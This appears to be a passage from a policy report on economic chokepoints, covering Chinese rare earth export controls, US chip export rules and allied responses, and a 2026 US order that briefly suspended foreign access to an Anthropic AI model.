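Japan has faced the most openly political restrictions. In January 2026, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said Japan would come to Taiwan's defence, China banned dual-use exports to the Japanese military and for any other use that could strengthen it. In February, it banned such exports to 20 Japanese organisations, including subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and the space agency JAXA, and put another 20 on a watch list, including Subaru and the magnet maker TDK. Taiwan's defence depends on Japanese ports and bases, so China had a strong reason to punish Japan for offering them.

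China had already halted rare earth shipments to Japan once, in 2010, after a Chinese fishing boat was in a collision in disputed waters. The price of dysprosium oxide rose from $91 a kilogram in January 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011. Japan responded by putting $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company that refines in Malaysia. Sanderson considers Japan the most successful country at finding suppliers outside China, yet about 76 percent of its rare earth imports still came from China in January 2026.

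The paused October controls may be the larger threat to South Korea. Their case-by-case reviews would cover materials and equipment for making memory chips with 256 or more layers, which Samsung and SK Hynix produce. A refusal could interrupt production at both companies, even if the rare earths involved cost very little.

### What governments gave up

European governments mostly asked China for faster licences. At a summit in Beijing in July 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said leaders had agreed on an improved mechanism for exports to the EU. Two months later, according to Fortune (2025), many companies still had serious shortages. China has offered the EU a "green channel" for applications, but in April 2026 Zhou was still advising companies to plan for the standard waiting time.

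The German embassy in Beijing gave China a list of companies whose applications it wanted approved first. *German Firms Hand Over Secrets* reports that the list helped larger companies and left smaller ones behind. The list also showed Beijing which companies Berlin considered most important.

Washington made the larger concession when it suspended its ownership rule. Sanderson thinks the rare earth controls probably also influenced Trump's decision to lower tariffs on China. The October package would have applied to every country, so Europe, Japan and South Korea also benefited when the United States negotiated a pause. They could lose that benefit in January 2027 because of an unrelated dispute between Washington and Beijing.

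The American account of the deal also promised general licences for American users "and their suppliers around the world", so an allied company that sells to American customers might get materials more easily than one that sells at home. According to SunSirs' *China Issues First Batch of Rare Earth Export License* (2025), China issued its first simplified licences to at least three magnet makers in December 2025 and tied each licence to specific customers. Tying licences to customers lets Beijing reward some foreign buyers while others wait.

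Allied governments have resisted mainly by paying for other supplies. Britain aims to get no more than 60 percent of any critical mineral from a single foreign country by 2035. The EU is planning a trial stockpile, and Japan is investing up to €110 million in a refinery in France. A stockpile could cover delays like those of 2025, but it wouldn't help much against a ban lasting years.

### A power built in refineries

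China gets this power from refining. It mined about 69 percent of the world's rare earths in 2025, but it does about 91 percent of separation and metal production and makes about 94 percent of sintered neodymium magnets. Rare earths occur together in the same ore, and separating them can take hundreds of chemical stages. Beijing has treated rare earths as strategic since the 1990s and has restricted exports of processing technology since at least 2002. In 2010, before large language models existed, it used its position against Japan.

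China had a central place in the network, a government willing to exploit it and customers without a substitute, so the third, fourth and fifth steps of the claim about AI and control held without the first two. The AI race may still have been part of China's motive. Pillsbury thinks China may have introduced the October package in response to American restrictions on Chinese technology companies, including chipmakers, though Sanderson attributes it to tariffs.

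*Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 study of supply-chain chokepoints, tests whether China simply had better geology. It uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each participant's share of a market and adds the results:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

The study calculates a market concentration score by country for ore reserves, mining and refining. The score is 10,000 if one country has the whole market and 2,500 if four countries have equal shares. American regulators call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

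| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

Concentration rises at each stage for all four minerals. Brazil has about a quarter of the world's rare earth reserves but mines almost none of them. The refining score for rare earths, graphite and cobalt is China's share squared (90 percent gives 8,100) and leaves out other countries. Including them could only raise the score, so the main finding would still hold. The study concludes that countries built these chokepoints and that others could build alternatives.

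The study's headline comparison is less convincing. It gives the use of frontier AI models a score of about 1,150 and rare earth processing a score of 8,100, but it counts models by company and minerals by country. The study's country shares for new frontier models in 2025 would give a score of about 4,000. Its provisional score for 2026, based on only 23 models, is 5,539, higher than the score for rare earth mining. The count by country is probably more useful to an ally worried about foreign governments, and it puts the scores for models much closer to those for minerals.

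A shortage of a rare earth metal is worse than a high price. If the metal makes up 0.1 percent of a product's cost, doubling its price raises the total cost by only 0.1 percent, but without the metal, the factory may not be able to make the product at all. The International Energy Agency estimates that full export controls would put more than $3 trillion of car production outside China at risk. This is the value of the cars that depend on the metals, so losses would be smaller if the controls were partial or brief.

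China is itself vulnerable because it depends on Myanmar for much of its heavy rare earth ore. Rebels there seized important mines in late 2024 and imposed a 20 percent levy. In March 2025, shipments to China were 89 percent lower than a year earlier. China announced its controls on heavy rare earths the following month, so it may partly have wanted to keep scarce metals for its own factories. If so, American concessions on chips or tariffs may never be enough to get China to drop the April licence requirements.

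### Whether better AI could get around the refineries

Anthropic expects a lead in AI to speed up materials research, so the leader might in principle escape its dependence on China for rare earths. AI could help find new ore, design magnets that need less of the scarce metals, or refine those metals outside China.

Finding ore would probably help least, since most countries' problem is turning ore into usable materials. Heavy rare earths are a partial exception, because miners find them in much lower concentrations and China has depleted its own deposits. But Rhodium cites an IEA average of about eight years to develop a rare earth mine outside China. *Artificial Intelligence* cites another IEA estimate, for mines in general, that construction alone takes four to five years at a known deposit. Even if AI eliminated all the work before construction, a mine begun in 2027 would not open until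 2031 or 2032.

Better magnets look more promising. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but they are only about a tenth as strong as neodymium magnets. Manufacturers have had more success using less rare earth material, cutting the amount per unit by nearly 30 percent since 2010. The US Department of Energy estimates that if prices doubled, makers of some magnets would use about 43 percent less of the heavy rare earths. AI could be well suited to this work, which involves testing many small changes to an alloy or a process.

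A new magnet formula would still need a factory to produce it, and most magnet factories are in China. Chinese companies are also trying to use less dysprosium and terbium. If an American laboratory discovered a better magnet, Chinese manufacturers could be the first to produce it, which would fit Ding's argument about adoption. Allies would gain from needing less dysprosium, but they might still buy the magnets from China.

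Automated refining would address the actual bottleneck. New refineries outside China lack experienced workers, and software that adjusted hundreds of separation stages might replace some of that experience. The refineries would still need machinery, and only a handful of companies outside China make important processing equipment, often at much higher cost and with long waits, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security at risk*. The IEA has also identified sulphuric acid, which refiners use to prepare the ore, as a bottleneck. China could use similar software in its own plants, which already run well.

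The new supply in 2025 and 2026 depended mainly on public money and guaranteed prices. In 2025, Lynas, with Japanese state backing, became the first company to separate heavy rare earths commercially outside China. The same year, MP Materials, an American miner with a price guarantee from the US Department of Defense, began producing magnet metal commercially. The US government committed almost $3 billion to rare earth companies over the two years. The IEA estimates that building more diverse supply chains would take about $60 billion over a decade (Holder, *IEA*). AI might reduce that cost, but governments would still have to protect new refineries from Chinese competitors, who can cut prices until a new entrant fails.

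The United States may end its dependence on Chinese rare earths well before its allies do. A Reuters analysis in Vinachem's *US set to narrow its rare earth gap, others not so much* (2025) projects that by 2030 American sources could meet about 95 percent of the country's demand for the main magnet metals, if companies finish their projects on time. China would still meet about 60 percent of world demand. Washington would then have less reason to bargain for a pause in China's controls that covers every country.

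Allies might be able to buy American rare earth surpluses, perhaps through Pax Silica, the partnership on AI supply chains that Washington launched in December 2025. That would make them less dependent on China but give the United States more control over their supply. Britain has already ceded some control to an American company, USA Rare Earth, which bought Less Common Metals in 2025. The Less Common Metals plant in Ellesmere Port is the only large commercial producer of rare earth metals and alloys outside Asia.

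## American chip rules and allied trade

In October 2025, China claimed the right to license magnets made in Germany, following an American example. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States requires licences for some goods that foreign companies make abroad using certain American technology or software. A version of the rule has existed since 1959, but Washington made little use of it until 2020, when it used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. The rule has since become the main way American chip policy binds allied companies.

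A separate American test, the *de minimis* rule, applies American law to a foreign product if controlled American parts exceed a set share of its value, usually 25 percent. China's 0.1 percent threshold works in much the same way. The foreign direct product rule depends instead on how a company made the product, so it can apply to a machine with very few American parts.

### One ASML machine under the rule

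ASML assembles deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners in the Dutch town of Veldhoven. These are older and less precise than its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. If ASML wanted to ship a DUV scanner to a Chinese-owned factory in Shanghai, it would have to check whether the US foreign-produced direct product rule covers the shipment. The version of the rule that applies to chipmaking machines dates from December 2024, when the Commerce Department published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*.

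1. The scanner has to be of a type on Washington's list. The more capable DUV scanners are.
2. ASML must have used listed American technology or software to make it, or the scanner must contain a chip from a factory that uses American equipment. Almost every chip factory in the world uses some, and a scanner contains a great many chips.
3. The destination has to be one that the rule covers, as China is.
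4. The scanner now counts as subject to American law, although the seller, the buyer and the machine are all outside the United States. ASML would need a licence from Washington, except that the rule exempts exports from more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which run their own controls. South Korea and Taiwan are not among them.

American officials cannot directly block shipments from ASML's factory in Veldhoven, the Netherlands, but an order cutting the company off from American parts would halt its production, because it makes the light sources for its scanners in San Diego.

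Washington's power over allied chip trade comes from American companies' long-standing position in chipmaking tools and chip design software, not from having better AI. Washington would have this power even if every frontier AI laboratory were abroad, but the AI race is its motive for using it.

### How the Netherlands and Japan came to have their own controls

The Dutch exemption followed years of American pressure. In 2019, after lobbying by American officials, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China, and ASML has never sold one there. In October 2022, Washington restricted what its own toolmakers could sell to Chinese factories. That left American companies worse off than their foreign competitors, and in January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to restrict sales too. Japan's controls took effect that July and covered 23 types of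 equipment. The Dutch controls on advanced DUV scanners followed in September, though neither government named China as the target.

A year later, the Netherlands extended its licensing to two older scanner models. The United States had already claimed control over sales of these models to some Chinese factories. The change returned licensing to the Dutch government, which now applies a restriction that originated in Washington.

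The controls cost companies less than might be expected from the politics. ASML estimated in early 2024 that they would affect 10 to 15 percent of its sales to China, but its total sales rose from €27.6 billion in 2023 to €32.7 billion in 2025. Chinese factories rushed to buy whatever they still could, so China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 36 percent in 2024. The Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron had a similar surge. For a while, the controls made both companies more dependent on Chinese customers.

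Retaliation was also a risk. In 2023, China announced export licensing for gallium and germanium three days after the Dutch government published its rules. In September 2026, Japan protested against Chinese measures that would limit Japanese exports of a chipmaking chemical, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026). The dispute over Taiwan may explain those measures just as well as chip controls do.

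### The AI Diffusion Rule

Until 2025, American chip controls mostly governed what allies could sell to China. In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule covering what allies could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted all countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Who was in it | Access to advanced AI chips |
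|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the UK and 10 EU members | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most other countries | Limited by national caps |
| 3 | China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes | Essentially none |

Seventeen of the EU's 27 members fell outside the top tier: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. So did 19 of NATO's 32 members: 14 of these EU states, plus Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey. Poland, which spends a larger share of its national income on defence than almost any other NATO member, got the same treatment as countries with no American security guarantee.

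The rule measured chips by "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The standard cap for a second-tier country, such as Poland, was 790 million for the three years to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in China, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, which is more than Poland could have imported under the cap in those three years.

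The cap had large exceptions. Orders below about 1,700 H100s a year did not count towards it, and a government that signed an agreement with Washington could double its allowance. A company that passed security checks could install computing power equivalent to up to 320,000 H100s in one country by 2027. Under a separate authorization, companies from the United States and other top-tier countries could place up to 7 percent of their computing power in any one second-tier country. ST&R's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes this authorization as a single approval for building data centres.

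A Polish ministry would therefore probably have found enough computing power, but much of it would have belonged to Microsoft, Google or Amazon. The cap was hardest on Polish companies that wanted to buy their own chips. This rule comes closest of all the American rules to supporting the claim that an AI lead brings control, because it relied on Nvidia's dominance in AI chips.

The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. It argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that every member state should be able to buy the chips. The American licences also posed a practical problem for the Commission because they would have treated Germany and Poland differently, even though goods move freely between them. Poland's digital minister and Nvidia also complained.

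On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued, among other things, that the tiers would have damaged relations with dozens of countries. Allies had protested against the rule and Nvidia had lobbied against it, and it is hard to know which mattered more.

The rule remained in the regulations for 18 months after the May decision, which people often call a repeal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that Washington formally removed most of it in November 2026. The same measure dropped a control on the trained parameters of certain closed AI models, though by then Washington had another way to restrict a model. The measure kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so a later administration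 could bring back caps on advanced chips for Poland or Portugal without claiming any new power over foreign-made chips.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, a company in Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other basic chips that cost a few cents each. These chips have almost nothing to do with AI, but a modern car contains hundreds of them. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned Nexperia since 2019, and the US government blacklisted Wingtech in December 2024.

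On September 29, 2025, the Commerce Department extended the blacklist to subsidiaries through its affiliates rule, so Nexperia faced the same restrictions as its owner. The next day, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself the power to block major decisions at the company. It accused Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of mismanagement and feared that he would move technology and production out of Europe. A court in Amsterdam suspended Zhang and gave an administrator control of the shares.

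The Dutch government denied acting on American orders, but court documents show that American officials had told Dutch diplomats in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to avoid the restrictions. The Dutch had their own reasons to intervene, but the American rule must have made waiting riskier.

On October 4, China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. The company makes its wafers largely in Hamburg and Manchester, but it sent about 70 percent of its output to China for finishing, mostly to a plant in Dongguan. Carmakers had small stocks of its chips and could not switch suppliers quickly because each replacement part needs testing. Honda stopped its factory in Celaya, Mexico, and cut output in the United States and Canada. The German parts maker Bosch cut some employees' hours.

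At the end of October, the United States and China eased the Netherlands' dispute over a company on Dutch territory as part of a bargain between Trump and Xi about other things. The United States paused the affiliates rule until November 9, 2026, with the option of an extension, as Jones Day reports. China began to exempt chips for civilian use from its ban, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19.

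Nexperia is still split. The European side stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and the Chinese side looked for its own supply. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia wants $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others for building a competing supply chain in China. On November 11, 2026, the Amsterdam court barred Wingtech from interfering in Nexperia's daily running and ordered it to withdraw some claims from a Chinese court. Penalties could reach €300 million. Wingtech will appeal and maintains that the ruling has no force in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (Global Times, 2026).

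The court-appointed officials are now looking for investors to buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech accuses the officials of proposing to separate the Chinese operations, but that they deny planning to divide the company.

An AI lead explains very little of this case. America's leverage came from its blacklist and China's from a packaging plant, and the chips were among the simplest on the market. The case is still good evidence for the fifth step of the claim, because carmakers could not replace a cheap part in time, just as they could not replace magnets.

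### Renting chips to Chinese companies

On November 19, 2026, Washington extended its licensing system to the foreign data centres where Chinese laboratories rent American chips.

A company anywhere in the world now needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, so it also covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together if they share work as one system. The rule has no *de minimis* allowance for American items built into foreign equipment. It also applies if a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer after its chips have arrived.

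The allied companies most exposed are cloud providers that rent to Chinese customers. The Japanese company Datasection, for example, has reportedly supplied Tencent with Nvidia chips in Osaka. Data centres that already had Chinese customers have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a required licence or risk losing access to future exports. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the US government's assertions about whether earlier arrangements were legal "significant but contestable".

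The same measure makes it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that an unapproved customer's design is not a restricted AI chip. TSMC and Samsung therefore have more to check before they accept an order.

The rule also gives American companies an advantage over allied ones. Advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington considers likely places for smuggling. Qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. A Japanese or French company building a data centre in Malaysia has to apply and wait, while Amazon does not. If smuggling were the only concern, Washington could have offered the same exemption to allied companies that passed the same checks.

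The rule's official purpose is to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing limits, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule for the bureau. This probably hindered allied diplomats, whose usual contacts on export controls are in the Commerce Department.

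### The bills before Congress

Congress wants tougher chip controls. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* noted earlier in 2026 that the administration had made no substantial update to its chip controls since December 2024 and had argued internally about letting Nvidia sell more powerful chips to China. On December 8, 2026, House and Senate negotiators put three tougher measures into their drafts of the annual defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week.

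The MATCH Act matters most to allied toolmakers. According to *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026), the current text would give allies 150 days to match American controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, after which the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines. It would also require a licence to service machines in Chinese factories. The measure would expire after five years.

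ASML has the most to lose. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that €5 billion to €7 billion of its sales in China were at risk, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). That is 15 to 21 percent of its 2025 sales. Morningstar also thinks demand is so strong that ASML could sell most of the affected machines elsewhere. Lost servicing revenue would be harder to replace because the machines that need servicing are already in China.

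CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon as targets too. The bill also covers machines that bond chips together, which the Dutch company BESI and South Korea's Hanmi make.

Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories in the Chinese cities of Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian. The MATCH Act exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, but the two companies still need US approval every year to bring in equipment, because the US government withdrew their standing permission in 2025. As of December 9, they were still waiting for the 2027 approvals, according to *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민* (권, 2026). A memory factory has to keep upgrading its machines to bring its costs down, so a late permit can be expensive.

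The AI Overwatch Act would require the Commerce Department to refuse licences to export the most powerful AI chips to companies in China. Nvidia would lose those sales, and TSMC and the Korean memory makers would lose the related orders. The Chip Security Act would give the department a year to require proof, such as audits or location checks, that chips sold abroad had not been smuggled. Allied cloud companies that buy American chips might then have to show the US government where they keep them. China's rare earth licensing similarly gathers information from customers.

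### A shared lead, decided in Washington

Supporters of the controls regard the chip lead as one that the United States shares with its allies. The opening section of an earlier, April version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) refers to an advantage that "the United States and its allies" have in the technologies behind AI. This view is largely true, since ASML, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix earn much of their income from that lead. Chinese companies would like to replace all four.

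A chip control can help the companies it burdens. 고 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*, reports that the MATCH Act could make it harder for Samsung and SK Hynix to run their Chinese factories, but could also delay the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC and help the Korean companies keep their market position. An allied government might reasonably accept that trade-off. It might also want to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military for reasons unrelated to Washington.

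Allied states increasingly do not make this choice themselves. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, doesn't dispute that some controls are necessary, but he calls the U.S. bill unnecessary given existing agreements and says Europe must decide its own economic future. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports similar objections from the Dutch foreign minister and the EU's trade commissioner. Chinese state media have an interest in publicizing a quarrel between allies, but Jetten's remarks show that the quarrel is real.

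The US government also changes policy for reasons that allies do not control. It wrote caps on chip exports to Poland and abandoned them within four months. It blacklisted companies like Nexperia, then suspended the rule in exchange for rare earths. It debated selling Nvidia's chips to China while American lawmakers were preparing to stop ASML from selling machines there. The AI Overwatch Act would at least bind American sellers too, making the burden more even.

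The controls protect a lead from which allied companies profit, but they also take trade decisions away from allied governments. The second effect matters more because the United States and its allies don't always agree about China. The 150-day deadline exists for cases in which they disagree.

### What allies can withhold

Allies supply ASML's EUV machines, fast memory from South Korea, and most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chip factories use to print circuits. The photoresist comes mainly from Japanese companies. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) bases its argument on American dependence on Korean chipmakers.

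An ally seems very unlikely to cut off any of these supplies. ASML would lose its best customers and perhaps its light sources, and Japan and South Korea depend on American troops.

A threat to withhold investment is more believable. Solidigm, an American subsidiary of SK Hynix, had considered spending $45 billion on two memory factories in New York State, which it wanted to pay for by expanding production in Dalian. Reuters reported on December 4, 2026 that Solidigm had dropped the plan after Washington delayed permits for the equipment, though the company says it has not made a decision. If the report is right, the United States lost two factories it wanted because of the controls, and South Korean negotiators have a useful example to cite.

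Allies also seem to win exceptions. The Netherlands and Japan avoided direct American licensing in December 2024 because they had their own controls, and the factories of Samsung and SK Hynix are exempt from the MATCH Act. These exceptions benefit the companies, but Washington can still set the general rule and decide who is exempt.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, flew to Washington on December 9 to try to stop the bill. If it becomes law by the end of the month and the 150 days start then, they will end around the end of May 2027. The Netherlands could match the American controls or let Washington impose them, and ASML would lose much the same sales either way. By matching them, the Dutch government would at least keep its own licensing office, and with it some say over individual machines.

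## The June 2026 order that cut off Claude Fable 5

The US government's power over chips comes from positions that American companies held long before anyone trained a large language model. In June 2026, it restricted an AI model itself. The order applied to foreigners, including those from allied countries, but no customer in any country could use Claude Fable 5 from June 12 until July 1. Anthropic had launched the model three days before the order.

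### From launch to return

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was open only to a small number of members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off every foreign national's access to the model, inside or outside the United States, including that of Anthropic's foreign employees. Officials had learned of a reported weakness in the safeguards meant to stop people from using Fable 5 for hacking.

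The order left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

Some American organisations regained access first. On June 26, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes those that regained access as American. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Glasswing's foreign members and some of its American ones were still waiting for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with the government.

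In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also offered officials earlier access to new models and computing power for testing them.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

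American export law developed to control goods and technical data, such as machine tools and blueprints. It also covers "deemed exports". If someone releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that imposes a licence requirement on one company with immediate effect. Washington had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

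The law's reach depends on what a foreigner receives. If a French researcher in Anthropic's San Francisco office works directly with the model's trained parameters, Anthropic has probably released the technology to her, because anyone with the parameters and enough chips can run the model. A German student in Boston or a civil servant in Lyon who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, while the parameters stay on the server.

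Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether such an answer amounts to a release. In 2016, the Commerce Department explained that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The closest comparison may be ordinary software. The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but excludes object code, the version a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously work back from object code to something like the source.

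That comparison weakens one likely government argument, that foreign laboratories could distil a model from its answers. If object code isn't a controlled release even though someone could reconstruct the source code from it, the possibility of distillation shouldn't obviously make a chatbot's answer one.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes the government's side more seriously. Export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. A model's answer could count as such information. This reading would avoid the problem of what "release" means, since the user plainly receives the answer. But it fits a ban on dangerous answers better than a ban on all foreign use, and the letter named the two models without specifying any kind of answer.

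The letter's legal citations are odd from an ally's point of view. One is to a rule about military intelligence users from a defined group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The order also cut off access for a Dutch hospital, which has nothing to do with those users or countries.

Congress seems to have doubted that existing law was enough. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the bill as an answer to a gap many people saw in the department's powers. A later order against a model would be much easier to defend under such a law.

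The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably gave the court less reason to rule on it. The threat of another such order works even without a ruling. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that AI companies now know the bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter and said that none had to. An ally's usual contacts at the State Department or the Pentagon may therefore have had no chance to object before the order cut off the models.

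### The security argument

If a government hears on a Friday that attackers may be able to misuse a public model, it has to decide what to do before it knows how bad the problem is. An ordinary rule, with public notice and comment, takes months. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, criticizes the order but describes export controls as the only tool the administration had.

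The danger was real, since a model that finds software flaws for defenders, as Mythos Preview had done, could also find them for attackers. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites a Politico report that the Treasury secretary and the White House cyber director told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the National Security Agency had verified the weakness. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order only after the company refused. If he is right, avoiding a serious attack was worth losing a new model for less than three weeks, including for allies, whose hospitals and banks use much of the same software.

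Anthropic disputes how serious the problem was. It found that weaker public models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same things. It also reports that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre considered the safeguards extremely strong before and after Anthropic improved them. The company had an obvious interest in these conclusions, and the government has not published the evidence outsiders would need to check them.

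Dividing users by nationality is harder to justify than the order's speed. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, who had helped Anthropic test its safeguards before the launch. A ban on foreigners makes some sense if the main fear is foreign intelligence services, but they are also the users most likely to pose as Americans.

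Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon and Anthropic were still in court over the department's decision to blacklist the company, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and President Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke". But Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A quarrel with Anthropic would not easily explain that request, which suggests that at least part of the concern was about the models.

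### What allied leaders said

The order came three days before G7 leaders met at Evian in France, so they had to react almost at once. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify afterwards (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

President Emmanuel Macron thought it was good that American officials recognised the danger of the most advanced models, but called their reaction in some ways "strictly nationalist", according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI*. He also appealed to Washington's commercial interest, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

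The European Commission mainly wanted an exemption. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, accepted that powerful models might need restrictions but objected to imposing them on a "trusted partner". Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told the summit that both sides would gain if Europeans could use the best models safely. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with Washington and said Europe had to catch up, according to The National (2026).

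National politicians were blunter. Rennolds (2026) collected reactions from the first day in *'Wake-up call'*. Al Carns, a British MP who had just resigned as armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model and British researchers had been studying it. Several French politicians, including a minister and the leader of the far-right National Rally, concluded that France needed its own models or more investment. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, called for Dutch models and said he wanted Fable 5 back.

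### What they did next

At Evian, the leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use restricted American models to strengthen their cyber defences. Macron expected progress within weeks. In October, Reiners found that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since the summit.

The EU's best opportunity to bargain came in late June, when it joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain partnership. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign. His main request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but he did not get one. France had dropped its objections to joining after hearing informally that the EU would not have to copy American chip controls, which would have limited what Europeans could sell.

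Most of the large sums that leaders mentioned in June came from plans that predated the order. Canada announced a $2.3 billion AI strategy on June 4 that included a national supercomputer and publicly controlled computing infrastructure. The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* notes that the strategy already described dependence on foreign cloud companies as a weakness. The Commission had drafted a package that aims for about €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. Fortune (2026) reported four days after the order that the Commission had not yet confirmed where the money would come from.

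The order may have made these plans easier to defend, but it can't have caused them. Its clearest diplomatic effect may be on relations between allies. By October, the EU and Canada were preparing a partnership that Reiners links to the search for bargaining power and for alternatives to American AI. Japan also turned to an ally after China halted rare earth shipments in 2010. It could invest in an existing company, the Australian miner Lynas, but nobody outside the United States and China had a model as good as Fable 5.

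### Getting into Mythos

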